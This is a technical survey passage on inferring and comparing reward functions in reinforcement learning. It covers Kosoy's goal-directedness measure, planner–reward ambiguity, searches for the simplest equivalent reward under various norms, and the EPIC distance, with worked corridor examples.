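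Under this definition, a computable policy π has a g of at most K(π), because it does at least as well as itself. If g is infinite, no computable policy can do as well as the agent, so the agent must be uncomputable. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, has an infinite g.

Switching to another programming language changes g by at most a constant. Kosoy contrasts this with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's intelligence measure, which is a policy's expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. For some languages, the agent that scores highest on their measure takes the same action forever, because the prior gives so much weight to environments where any other action leads to the lowest possible reward from then on.

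In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), she revised the definition again. Xu and Rivera write the new version as

g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of (the smallest K(π′)) − K(U, M).

Here M is a universal computer, and the agent's beliefs are the Solomonoff prior for programs that run on M. The smallest K(π′) is again taken over policies at least as good as π. Contrived beliefs now increase K(U, M), because a computer that gives a large weight to a complicated environment must have that environment built in. The formula still minimises over equivalent utility functions, for the same reason as before.

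Kosoy interprets the new g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. She conjectures that most randomly generated policies have low g even though their descriptions are long. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls the unbounded version a toy model and expects a more realistic one to penalize the use of computation.

### When the planner is unknown too

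The collapse assumes that the agent maximises its reward, possibly with an entropy bonus. Armstrong and Mindermann also allow the planner to vary, so that it can include a person's biases and errors. They show that three artificial combinations of planner and reward fit any deterministic policy π:

| Name | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
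| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for others |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for others |

All three pairs in the table are nearly as short as the shortest planner–reward pair that fits the policy π. Running the shortest pair's planner on its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three. If these steps add at most c bits in the chosen language, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair.

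Limiting the complexity of the reward doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is as simple as possible because the planner contains the whole policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Even if the planner and the reward had to be about equally complex, a pair could meet that requirement by being indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

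Penalising computing time doesn't help either. The indifferent planner takes about as long as π itself. The greedy planner looks slower, because it has to run π once for each action to find the one that gives a reward of 1. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if planners can read the reward's program, the greedy planner can detect that the program is a wrapper around π and run π just once.

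Kosoy's measure rules out all three rewards because it doesn't select for the shortest pair. If the reward is 0 for everything, every policy does as well as π, including very simple ones, so g cannot be positive. The greedy pair's reward is about as complex as the policy. Under the anti-greedy pair's reward, π is the worst possible policy, so every other policy does at least as well. For the same reason, the measure can usually distinguish a reward from its negative. But this works only under the normative assumption that the agent is trying to maximise something.

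They also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the artificial ones. A reasonable explanation has to imply how far each of a person's decisions falls short of what they want. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include the size of every such bias. By contrast, the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that every action is equally bad.

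The support for this conjecture is mostly qualitative. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple method for separating what people want from their mistakes.

A critic in an online discussion suggested that the reasonable explanation might be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. If so, the shortest descriptions of the artificial pairs would contain the reasonable planner and reward, because those pairs all contain the policy, and a search for short explanations would find the reasonable one first. Armstrong replied that a compressed file that unpacks into two complicated pictures must be larger than a file for one of them, unless the second picture follows easily from the first. In this analogy, the two pictures are the person's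 behaviour and their biases, and nobody has found a simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour.

Even if the critic is right, simplicity would be only weak evidence. The artificial pairs would be within c bits of the shortest, so a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour the reasonable explanation over any of them by a factor of at most 2^c. The opposite planner paired with the negated reward would be about as close to the shortest.

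### Could a sufficiently intelligent agent have only one goal?

Contrary to Armstrong's view, Kosoy conjectured that, informally, intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. More exactly, if a policy has a high enough g for both a first and a second combination of utility function and prior, then a policy that is optimal for the second is almost optimal for the first. The required g depends on the first combination and on how close to optimal "almost" has to be.

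A commenter objected that two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy, so the conjecture doesn't show that behaviour reveals the utility function. Kosoy replied that it doesn't have to, because the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, ideally better than the observed agent does, by using more computing power. Any utility function whose optimal policies also serve the true one is enough for that. But she added that she thought her formal statement was false, although some other version might be true.

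*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a related conjecture about an idealised case, in which one policy is optimal for two computable utility functions under the same Solomonoff prior. Kosoy conjectured that the two functions must be equivalent in a local sense, allowing for small differences in reward that don't affect behaviour. When a reader asked whether one could change the utility function in situations that the agent never reaches, Kosoy replied in the comments that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". If one chooses an action that the agent never takes and sets the utility of everything that follows it to 0, the agent will still never take that action.

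This counterexample works like an optimality-preserving transformation, which can make a rejected action worse by any amount. Kosoy suggested several repairs, such as letting utility depend only on what the agent observes. A commenter then gave two utility functions, 1 − 2^−k and 1 − 3^−k, where k is the number of times a certain observation appears at the start. They are not locally equivalent, but the commenter argued that always taking the same action would be optimal for both, given reasonable assumptions about the prior.

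If the agent's prior is also unknown, there is another ambiguity, because halving an outcome's probability and doubling its utility leaves its contribution to expected utility unchanged. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

### A measure with no charge for complexity

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, the measure that gave the mouse scores of 0.19 and 0.69, has no term for complexity. Let π_β be the maximum-entropy policy for a reward R with parameter β, and let n be the number of available actions. MacDermott and colleagues define the score of a policy π for R as

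the largest value, over all β, of E_π[Σ (log π_β(a|s) + log n)],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and log n sets the score of random guessing to zero.

The score is independent of the reward's scale only because β can vary. With β fixed at 1 and utilities of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the average log-probability of a perfect mouse's choice is −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018, so the same mouse would seem more goal-directed.

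Adding a constant to the total utility doesn't change the score either, and neither does potential shaping, since it leaves every maximum-entropy policy unchanged. All rewards in an ordering class therefore have the same score, so there is nothing to minimise. In the five-state corridor, an agent that walks from state 0 to the exit makes four decisions and scores 4 log 2, or about 2.77, for both the sparse reward and its shaped version. The agent also scores 2.77 for "−1 for going left", because a policy gets the maximum score for any reward that makes it the only optimal policy.

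When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a set of candidate rewards. If the set contains every reward, this score measures only how predictable the agent is. The log-policy reward perfectly predicts any policy with nonzero probabilities, so the score for each decision becomes log n minus the entropy of the agent's choice. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. A mouse that follows any rule 80% of the time and breaks it otherwise scores 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, whether or not the rule has anything to do with cheese.

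MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They address it by considering only rewards that depend on chosen variables other than the agent's actions, such as the environment's states. In the corridor, this restriction excludes nothing, because the next state shows which way the agent went. Suppose an agent goes right at states 0 and 2 and left at states 1 and 3, so that it moves back and forth forever. Suppose also that the rewards for entering states 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.7, 1.2, −2.6, 3.1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent's move is better than the alternative by exactly 1 in every state, so its policy is the only optimal one and gets the maximum score.

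The same method works for all 16 deterministic policies. It first gives each state a number W, chosen so that the agent always moves to whichever of the two possible next states has the higher W. This is always possible in the corridor because the comparisons never form a loop. V(s) is the higher W of the two possible next states from s, with V = 0 at the exit, and the reward for entering s is W(s) − 0.9V(s). Each move is then worth the W of the state it leads to. The method also works in longer corridors, so even a policy chosen by 1,024 coin tosses is the only optimal policy for some reward on states.

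The choice of candidate rewards also mattered in MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, which used a small grid with a cliff, a goal and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. When they let a neural network choose the reward for each state, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. For a policy that acted at random 10% of the time, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the reward the network found. The score does not penalise narrower goals, a problem that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* illustrates with its tennis match.

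MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative to restricting the variables. In the long corridor, one could count a decision in each of the 1,024 states, measure the score in bits and subtract the length of the shortest reward that predicts every decision. "Always go right" would score 1,024 bits minus a small penalty. A policy chosen by coin tosses would also start with 1,024 bits, but the penalty would cancel nearly all of them. This restores the contrast between the two policies, but the shortest reward is about as long as the shortest program for the policy, so the final score is roughly the number of bits saved by compressing the policy's lookup table. "Always go left" would therefore score about as well as "always go right".

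## How can the simplest equivalent reward be found?

No search is guaranteed to find the simplest reward in a class, because K is uncomputable. A search is still worth running, because any member it finds gives an upper bound on the class complexity. Researchers developed most available methods to make learnt rewards readable to people, or to get a single answer from inverse reinforcement learning. These methods minimise something easier to compute than length, such as the number of non-zero rewards or the sum of their sizes. In the five-state corridor, which reward counts as simplest depends on which of these quantities is minimised.

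### Searching over potentials

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave start from a learnt reward that may be too complicated to check by eye. Their method requires an equivalence relation, which defines which rewards count as the same, and a cost function J, which measures how hard a reward is to read. It then looks for the equivalent reward with the lowest cost.

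The method uses potential shaping without scaling as its equivalence relation, so searching the class means searching for a potential Φ. In a small environment Φ is a table with one number per state, and in a larger one it can be a small neural network. Gradient descent adjusts Φ until the value of the cost function stops falling. The cost function has to be differentiable, but the original reward doesn't, because the method only uses its values.

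The potential must stay at 0 in terminal states. Otherwise, the search could set the exit's potential in the corridor to −1/0.9. The last move would then earn 1 + 0.9 × (−1/0.9) = 0, so the sparse reward would become zero for every move. That reward would be very simple, but it would no longer give the agent a reason to leave.

Jenner and Gleave try two kinds of cost:

- The sparsity cost is the average of f(r) over moves, where r is the reward for a move.
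- The smoothness cost is the average of f(r − r') over pairs of consecutive moves, where r and r' are their rewards.

Here f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). Both replace a direct count of non-zero rewards, because the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes it useless for gradient descent, and because noise in a learnt reward usually leaves no entry at exactly zero.

In the corridor, shaping the sparse reward with a potential of 10/9 in states 0 to 3 gives −1/9 for every move, including the last. This is the textbook's "−1 for every step" divided by 9. Consecutive rewards never differ, so this is the only member of the class at this scale with zero smoothness cost.

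### What the search recovered

The first experiments used 10×10 gridworlds, in which a heatmap can show the reward for every move. In one, the reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave disguised this reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal, minus that distance, or a random potential. In all three cases the search returned a reward close to the original. In a second gridworld the original reward wasn't sparse, because it favoured a particular diagonal path, but the search still recovered a similar reward.

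Learnt rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some models on simulated demonstrations and others on simulated comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Preprocessing made the goal square stand out somewhat more in the comparison-trained models, but they still looked very noisy. The models trained on demonstrations differed from the true reward even more. The search had removed shaping in earlier tests, so these results suggest that the learnt rewards were not shaped versions of the true reward. The remaining noise is probably error in the models.

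Mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, has infinitely many possible moves, so the researchers plotted the reward over time along expert runs. They trained one model on comparisons based on the true reward. They trained another on comparisons based on the true reward plus shaping by the optimal value function, to imitate human judges who give credit for progress. Preprocessing simplified both models' plots, especially the second's, and optimizing for sparsity worked better than optimizing for smoothness. When the researchers shaped the true reward by hand with simple linear potentials, the logarithmic costs recovered it exactly, apart from a constant shift.

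The evidence for readability consists of these plots, which depend on the moves chosen for averaging. In the gridworlds, every possible move counted equally. If the average in the corridor included only the moves of an agent that always goes right, the advantage function would be 0 for each of them. Its sparsity cost would then be zero and its plot blank, even though it has a penalty in every state.

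Jenner and Gleave consider the shaping class too big, because a learning algorithm may end up with different policies for equivalent rewards, but also too small, because it preserves behaviour under all conceivable transition probabilities, including some that a user may know can never occur. A larger class might remove more of the noise, but in some environments the displayed reward could then favour different behaviour from the reward in use.

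### Counting rewards and adding up their sizes

With the scale fixed, a sparsity penalty that counts non-zero entries across all eight moves in the five-state corridor is lowest for the sparse reward, which has one such entry. Every other reward in the shaping class has more.

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, or eight times the first of the two sparsity costs. It is 1 for the sparse reward and 0.0729 + 0.1539 + 0.171 + 0.19 = 0.588 for the advantage function, so by this measure the advantage function's four small penalties are simpler than the sparse reward's single positive reward. The logarithmic version gives the same ranking, with 0.545 for the advantage function and 0.693 for the sparse reward.

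No other member of the class has a lower L1 norm. To prove this, we can give every left move the weight −1 and the right moves from states 0, 1, 2 and 3 the weights −0.8, −0.62, −0.458 and 0.588, then multiply each reward by its weight and add up the results. Shaping never changes this total, so it is 0.588 for every member of the class, including the sparse reward and the reward shaped with (3, 1, 4, 2, 0). No weight has an absolute value above 1, so the total can't exceed the L1 norm, which must therefore be at least 0.588 for every member.

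Statisticians and engineers meet the same problem when they look for the solution of a set of linear equations with the fewest non-zero entries. Zhao (2013), in *RSP-Based Analysis for Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Solutions to Underdetermined Linear Systems*, notes that this problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Minimising the L1 norm instead is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. Zhao proved that a sparsest solution is the only L1 minimiser if and only if there are weights like those above that equal 1 on its positive entries and −1 on its negative ones, and lie strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere else. For the sparse reward, the exit move would need a weight of 1, but in the five-state corridor it can reach only 0.588.

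With γ = 0.9, the L1 norm selects the sparse reward when the corridor has at least eight states before the exit. The penalties in the advantage function add up to 1.9 − 1.8V, where V is the value of state 0 under the sparse reward, and V shrinks as the corridor gets longer. At eight states, V falls below 1/2, so the sum exceeds 1 and weights that satisfy Zhao's condition exist. The L1 norm therefore selects the sparse reward in the 1,024-state corridor, and a similar effect may explain why it did well in the 10×10 gridworlds.

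However, the turning point depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0.99, it comes when the corridor has 70 states before the exit. The length of the instruction "reach the exit" doesn't depend on the discount rate, but minimizing the L1 norm can produce a single positive reward at one rate and a penalty in every state at another.

### The divergence-free representative

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared rewards. Minimising it needs no gradual search, because the answer is the solution of a set of linear equations. *Calculus on MDPs* derives these equations by treating shaping as a discounted version of the gradient in vector calculus. The matching notion of divergence, with equal weights on all states and moves, is

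div R(s) = (sum of rewards for moves out of s) − γ × (sum of rewards for moves into s).

The sparse reward has a divergence of 1 at state 3, since leaving through the exit gives a reward of 1 and moving into state 3 gives none. The paper proves that every class of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one member with zero divergence in every state, and that this member has the smallest L2 norm in the class.

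We can treat a reward for the corridor as a point in eight-dimensional space. The shaping terms form a flat subspace, and the divergence-free rewards are the ones at right angles to it. Any reward is the sum of a shaping term and a divergence-free part. Subtracting that shaping term leaves the divergence-free part, which is the shortest possible remainder, just as the shortest line from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle.

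In the corridor, the potential at the exit is 0 and the other four are unknown. Setting the divergence of the shaped reward to zero in states 0 to 3 gives

1.82Φ(0) = 1.8Φ(1)

3.62Φ(1) = 1.8Φ(0) + 1.8Φ(2)

3.62Φ(2) = 1.8Φ(1) + 1.8Φ(3)

2.81Φ(3) = 1.8Φ(2) + 1.

The solution is about 0.878, 0.888, 0.907 and 0.937. Shaping the sparse reward with it gives the last column of this table.

| Move | Sparse reward | Advantage function | Divergence-free reward |
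|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | −0.073 | −0.088 |
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.079 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.098 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.071 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.108 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.064 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.120 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.063 |

At state 3, the divergence-free member's outgoing rewards, −0.120 and 0.063, add up to about −0.058, which is 0.9 times the incoming reward of −0.064. All eight entries are non-zero because squaring makes one large number count much more than several small ones.

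The next table compares these three rewards with the smoothest one.

| Reward | Non-zero entries | L1 norm | Squared L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage function | 4 | 0.588 | 0.094 |
| Divergence-free reward | 8 | 0.691 | 0.063 |
| −1/9 for every move | 8 | 0.889 | 0.099 |

Lengthening the corridor solved the problem for the L1 norm, but it doesn't for the L2 norm. The sparse reward always has a divergence of 1 in the state next to the exit, so it can never be the divergence-free member.

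The equations also depend on how much weight each move gets. *Calculus on MDPs* leaves this choice open, partly because no choice is neutral in continuous environments, where the meaning of equal weights depends on the coordinates. If left moves count far more than right moves, the minimum in the corridor approaches the sparse reward, because the potentials then have to keep the reward for left moves at 0. If right moves count far more, the minimum approaches the advantage function. These are the same two rewards that the economists' anchors selected, so choosing the weights can amount to choosing the reward, which the norm was supposed to do.

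Finding the divergence-free member to use as the canonical form requires only the list of possible moves, not their probabilities. The paper also proves that canonicalisation never increases the L2 distance between two rewards, so a little noise in a reward can't change its representative much. Skalse and colleagues use minimal norms to pick representatives of larger classes, where differences due to S'-redistribution must also be removed.

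### A norm needs a fixed scale

All these comparisons kept the scale of the reward fixed. If the class allows positive scaling, neither the L1 nor the L2 norm has a minimum. Dividing a reward by a thousand divides both norms by a thousand without changing behaviour, and repeating the division brings the reward ever closer to the zero reward, which lies outside the class. Scaling does not change the number of non-zero entries.

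One remedy is to require the largest penalty in the advantage function to be 1, which multiplies all the rewards compared above by the same number (about 5.26) and keeps their order. Another is to divide each reward by its own largest entry. This reverses the L1 result, because the sparse reward then scores 1 and the advantage function scores 0.588/0.19, or about 3.1. The choice of normalization can therefore change which reward counts as simplest.

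Inverse reinforcement learning has had to deal with the scale from the start, because the zero reward fits all behaviour. Ng and Russell's method of 2000 looks for a reward that makes the observed policy optimal by a wide margin and also has a small L1 norm. In the version of Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, the method maximises

(sum over states of the margin between the observed action and the next best) − λ × (L1 norm of the reward),

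while no reward may exceed a fixed bound in size. Without the bound, a reward with a positive score could grow forever. The number λ sets the price of complexity, and if it is too high the zero reward wins. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the point at which this happens and suggest choosing λ just below it to get the "simplest" reward.

In a test on a 16×16 gridworld with λ = 2, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean they were proportional) and led to the same action in 94% of states. The calculation took 1.65 seconds.

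This search covers every reward that makes the policy optimal, a much larger set than the shaping class. Suppose that in the corridor the method can reward each move separately, with a bound of 1. A penalty of 1 for going left at one state adds 1 to the sum of the margins, but a reward of 1 at the exit adds only 0.588. For any λ between 0.8 and 1, the result is exactly "−1 for going left", and above λ = 1 it is the zero reward. The recommended setting therefore returns a reward that restates the policy as a penalty, and Jenner and Gleave's narrower class excludes that reward.

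### Simplicity over time

Some goals change. An animal may explore until it is thirsty, look for water and then go home. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study maximum-entropy agents whose reward r_t may differ at each time step t, up to a final step T. They start from the finite-time version of the formula for the log-policy reward. With β = 1, the rewards that produce the policy π are exactly those of the form

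r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s')],

where ν can be any function of state and time that is 0 at the end. All of these equations are linear in r and ν, so the search for a simple reward becomes a search among the solutions of a linear system.

The first measure of simplicity is the number of times the reward changes. Minimising a count is usually hard, but here a greedy algorithm finds the exact minimum in polynomial time. It works backwards from the end, first finding the longest final stretch that one unchanging reward can explain. It then fixes the values at the start of that stretch and repeats the search for the time before it. It finds each boundary by repeated halving, so it tests only a few candidate stretches per change.

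Potential shaping ensures that the reward a greedy method chooses for a late stretch doesn't make an earlier stretch harder to explain. If an unchanging reward explains a stretch with one set of end values, adding the same shaping term at every step gives another unchanging reward that explains it with any other set. (The paper's proof alters only the last reward of the stretch, which would make the reward change, but shaping every step fixes the proof.) Whether a stretch needs a switch therefore doesn't depend on what comes later. A reward that explains a stretch also explains every part of it, so ending a stretch early never helps.

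In tests on a 5×5 gridworld with 50 time steps and five switches, the algorithm found all five switches when it received the exact policy. With estimated policies it needed a huge amount of data:

| Trajectories observed | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

Shehab and colleagues let the estimated log-probabilities vary within confidence bounds, since even small errors would otherwise destroy the pattern. With little data the bounds are wide, and a reward with few switches fits inside them. The algorithm never found more switches than there were. The estimated complexity of a goal can therefore rise as more data is collected, even if the agent stays the same.

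The paper's second measure is the number of features. If the rewards at all time steps are mixtures of a few fixed patterns, such as "at home" and "at the water", then a table with one column per time step has a low rank, so a few columns are enough to build all the others. Minimising the rank is hard in general, so the paper instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. The nuclear norm stands in for the rank much as the L1 norm does for the number of non-zero entries. This method lacks the greedy algorithm's guarantee.

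When there were two true features, the method recovered both, and more cleanly than an earlier method did. The comparison is not entirely even, because the earlier method could not handle as many demonstrations and received far fewer. The recovered features were also aligned with the true ones before plotting, since a low-rank table can be split into features in many ways.

Testing in new environments gives better evidence that the simple reward was worth finding. The researchers added walls to the gridworld in one case and "sticky" squares, which are hard to leave, in the other. They computed the best policy for the recovered reward and scored how well that policy predicted the behavior of an agent with the true reward, with higher scores meaning better predictions.

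| Source of the policy | With walls | With sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method with changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Standard method with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The data from the first gridworld could not show which of the equivalent rewards would carry over. The preference for few features helped because the true reward had few features. Neither measure penalises irregularity within a single time step. For example, a random table of rewards that never changes over time has no switches and a rank of 1.

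### Norms and codes

A norm measures how large the numbers are, not how many bits it takes to write them down. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The second is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes longer to write than 1/10. The paper also notes that a network could store an entire body of text in the digits of one weight, so counting non-zero weights isn't a reliable measure of complexity either. Similarly, a sparse reward given only at the exit could store a long message in its digits.

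In the corridor, the sparse reward's only nonzero value is 1. The divergence-free reward assigns exactly 5,217,031/83,022,131 to the same move, and the numerator and denominator alone take 50 bits. A program in a general-purpose language can solve the four equations instead of storing this value, so K is much less sensitive to which equivalent reward is chosen. But a practical code that lists values would need more bits for the member with the smallest L2 norm than for almost any other reward considered so far.

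Abudy and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in training. They took small recurrent networks that solved six language tasks perfectly and used an evolutionary search to see whether each measure of simplicity would preserve them. One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of correctly nested round and square brackets. The perfect network for this task took 579 bits.

| What the search penalised | Size of final network | Excess loss on test strings |
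|---|---|---|
| Description length | 327 bits | 2% |
| L1 norm | 1,629 bits | 16% |
| L2 norm | 2,248 bits | 21% |

The norms pushed the search away from a correct solution it already had, and the final networks took far more bits to describe. This result is about networks, but it would be the same mistake to assume that a reward with a small norm has a short description.

Norms are appealing because they are easier to minimize with gradient descent. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the penalties around an optimal network and finds smooth surfaces for the L1 and L2 norms but a highly irregular one for description length. A tiny change to a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one, so description length gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

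Other methods search directly among representations of the reward that have a length. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) represent the reward as a machine with a few internal states that reacts to events in the environment. They express the search as a logic problem for a standard solver, and prove that with enough information about the policy, the method recovers the true machine up to an equivalence class. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model reads expert demonstrations and writes the reward as Python code. The length of that code is an upper bound on the complexity of the reward, up to a constant that depends on the choice of language.

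The two approaches can work together. Minimising a norm takes little compute, so one can use several norms to generate candidates from the same shaping class, then write each candidate in one fixed code and keep the shortest. In the five-state corridor, the candidates would include the sparse reward, "−1/9 for every move" and two longer tables. The norms would only supply the candidates, and the final choice would depend on the code.

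## How do EPIC and DARD compare rewards without being misled by shaping?

A search over potentials simplifies one reward at a time. Comparing two rewards, such as a learnt reward and the true one it should match, is a different problem. Learnt rewards contain errors, so the two will rarely be exactly equivalent, and it is more useful to measure how far they are from equivalence.

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. In the five-state corridor, the L2 norm of the difference between the sparse reward and its version shaped with (3, 1, 4, 2, 0) is 5.93, while the norm of the difference between the sparse reward and its own negative is only 2. By this measure, a reward for leaving is closer to a penalty for leaving than to an equivalent reward for leaving.

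Researchers have usually evaluated a learnt reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it can make a good reward look bad, if training fails, or a bad reward look good. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learnt reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the worst of the three.

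### A canonical reward that cancels any potential

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares rewards without training an agent. It replaces each reward with a canonical version that shaping cannot affect, then measures how well the two canonical rewards correlate.

The canonical version of R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

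Here S and S' are states drawn independently from one chosen distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. Let m(s) be the average of R(s, A, S'), which is the average reward for jumping from s to a random state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The formula then becomes

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

Shaping by a potential Φ adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term. It also changes m(s) by γF − Φ(s), where F is the average potential, because every jump from s to a random state subtracts Φ(s) and adds γ times that state's potential. In the canonical reward, the −Φ(s) from the first term cancels the +Φ(s) from −m(s), and the γΦ(s') cancels the −γΦ(s') from γm(s'). The remaining multiples of F sum to zero.

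An example with two states, A and B, shows the cancellation. Both states are equally likely, γ is 0.9, and the reward is 1 for moving from A to B and 0 otherwise. Then m(A) = 0.5, m(B) = 0 and M = 0.25, so the canonical reward for A → B is 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.275. Shaping the reward with Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0 changes three of the four rewards but none of the canonical values.

| Move | Reward | Shaped reward | Canonical value of both |
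|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0 | −0.2 | −0.275 |
| A → B | 1 | −1 | 0.275 |
| B → A | 0 | 1.8 | 0.225 |
| B → B | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |

EPIC's canonical reward belongs to the shaping class. The terms γm(s') − m(s) are a shaping term with m as the potential, and the constant −γM is also a shaping term when γ is below 1. In the example, a potential of 2.75 for A and 2.25 for B turns the original reward into the canonical one. The canonical reward's complexity can therefore represent the complexity of the class, once a rule such as dividing by the standard deviation fixes the scale.

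In tasks that end, EPIC's potential is generally not 0 at the exit, so one has to treat the exit as a state in which the agent stays forever and count the canonical reward for staying there.

### From canonical rewards to a distance

To compare two canonical rewards, EPIC draws moves from a coverage distribution, which sets how much each move counts, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two values for each move. The distance is

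√((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for a reward and its negative. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change ρ, so all members of a shaping class are at distance 0 from one another. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality but can be 0 for two different rewards. The inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query. If a substitute that is easier to query is within ε of the true reward, a learnt reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the substitute.

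In the two-state example with all four moves weighted equally, EPIC puts a reward of 1 for A → B at a distance of 0.10 from a reward of 1 for B → A, but 0.88 from a reward of 1 for A → A. Subtracting the rewards directly makes both pairs equally different, since each pair disagrees by 1 on two moves. EPIC's distances make more sense because an agent rewarded for A → B or for B → A has to go back before it can earn the reward again, so it keeps switching states, while an agent rewarded for A → A stays at A.

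### The regret bound

A small distance should mean that an agent trained on one reward does well by the other. Gleave and colleagues prove that for finite environments. Suppose an agent follows an optimal policy for R₂ when the true reward is R₁. Its regret, the return it loses by doing so, is at most

16K‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution fits. At every time step and for every move, the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes that move must be at most K times the move's weight in the coverage distribution. If the distribution gives no weight to a move that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply. A uniform distribution over all triples of state, action and next state always works, with K at most the number of triples.

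Neither the canonical reward nor the distance depends on the transition probabilities, so one measurement gives a bound for any environment in which K is finite. The rollout method only gives information about the environment in which the agent ran. The bound also has a version for continuous environments, which requires the rewards to vary smoothly.

The bound is loose, though. In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts at A and can freely choose between staying and switching. K is then 4 and the root-mean-square reward is 0.5, so the bound is 320 times the distance. The best possible return is about 5.26, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.016. For the rewards on A → B and B → A, the bound on regret is 32, but the actual regret is 0. *STARC* later proved that EPIC fails a stricter test of this kind, called soundness.

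A large distance, however, does not imply any regret. In an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, every policy is equally good under every reward. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments.

### Searching the class instead

EPIC compares a fixed representative of each reward's class. As a baseline, Gleave and colleagues tested NPEC (Nearest Point in Equivalence Class), which instead searches one reward's whole class for the member closest to the other reward. It searches only one class because searching both would be useless, as scaling can shrink both rewards towards zero. NPEC then divides the result by the other reward's distance from zero, found in the same way. The final value can depend on which reward comes first. In large environments, NPEC has to search by gradient descent,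 which may not find the nearest member.

Another baseline, ERC (Episode Return Correlation), applies the Pearson distance to the returns of whole episodes. Shaping does not affect this distance if all episodes start in the same state. If the starting state varies, suitable shaping can push the ERC distance between any two rewards towards 0 or 1.

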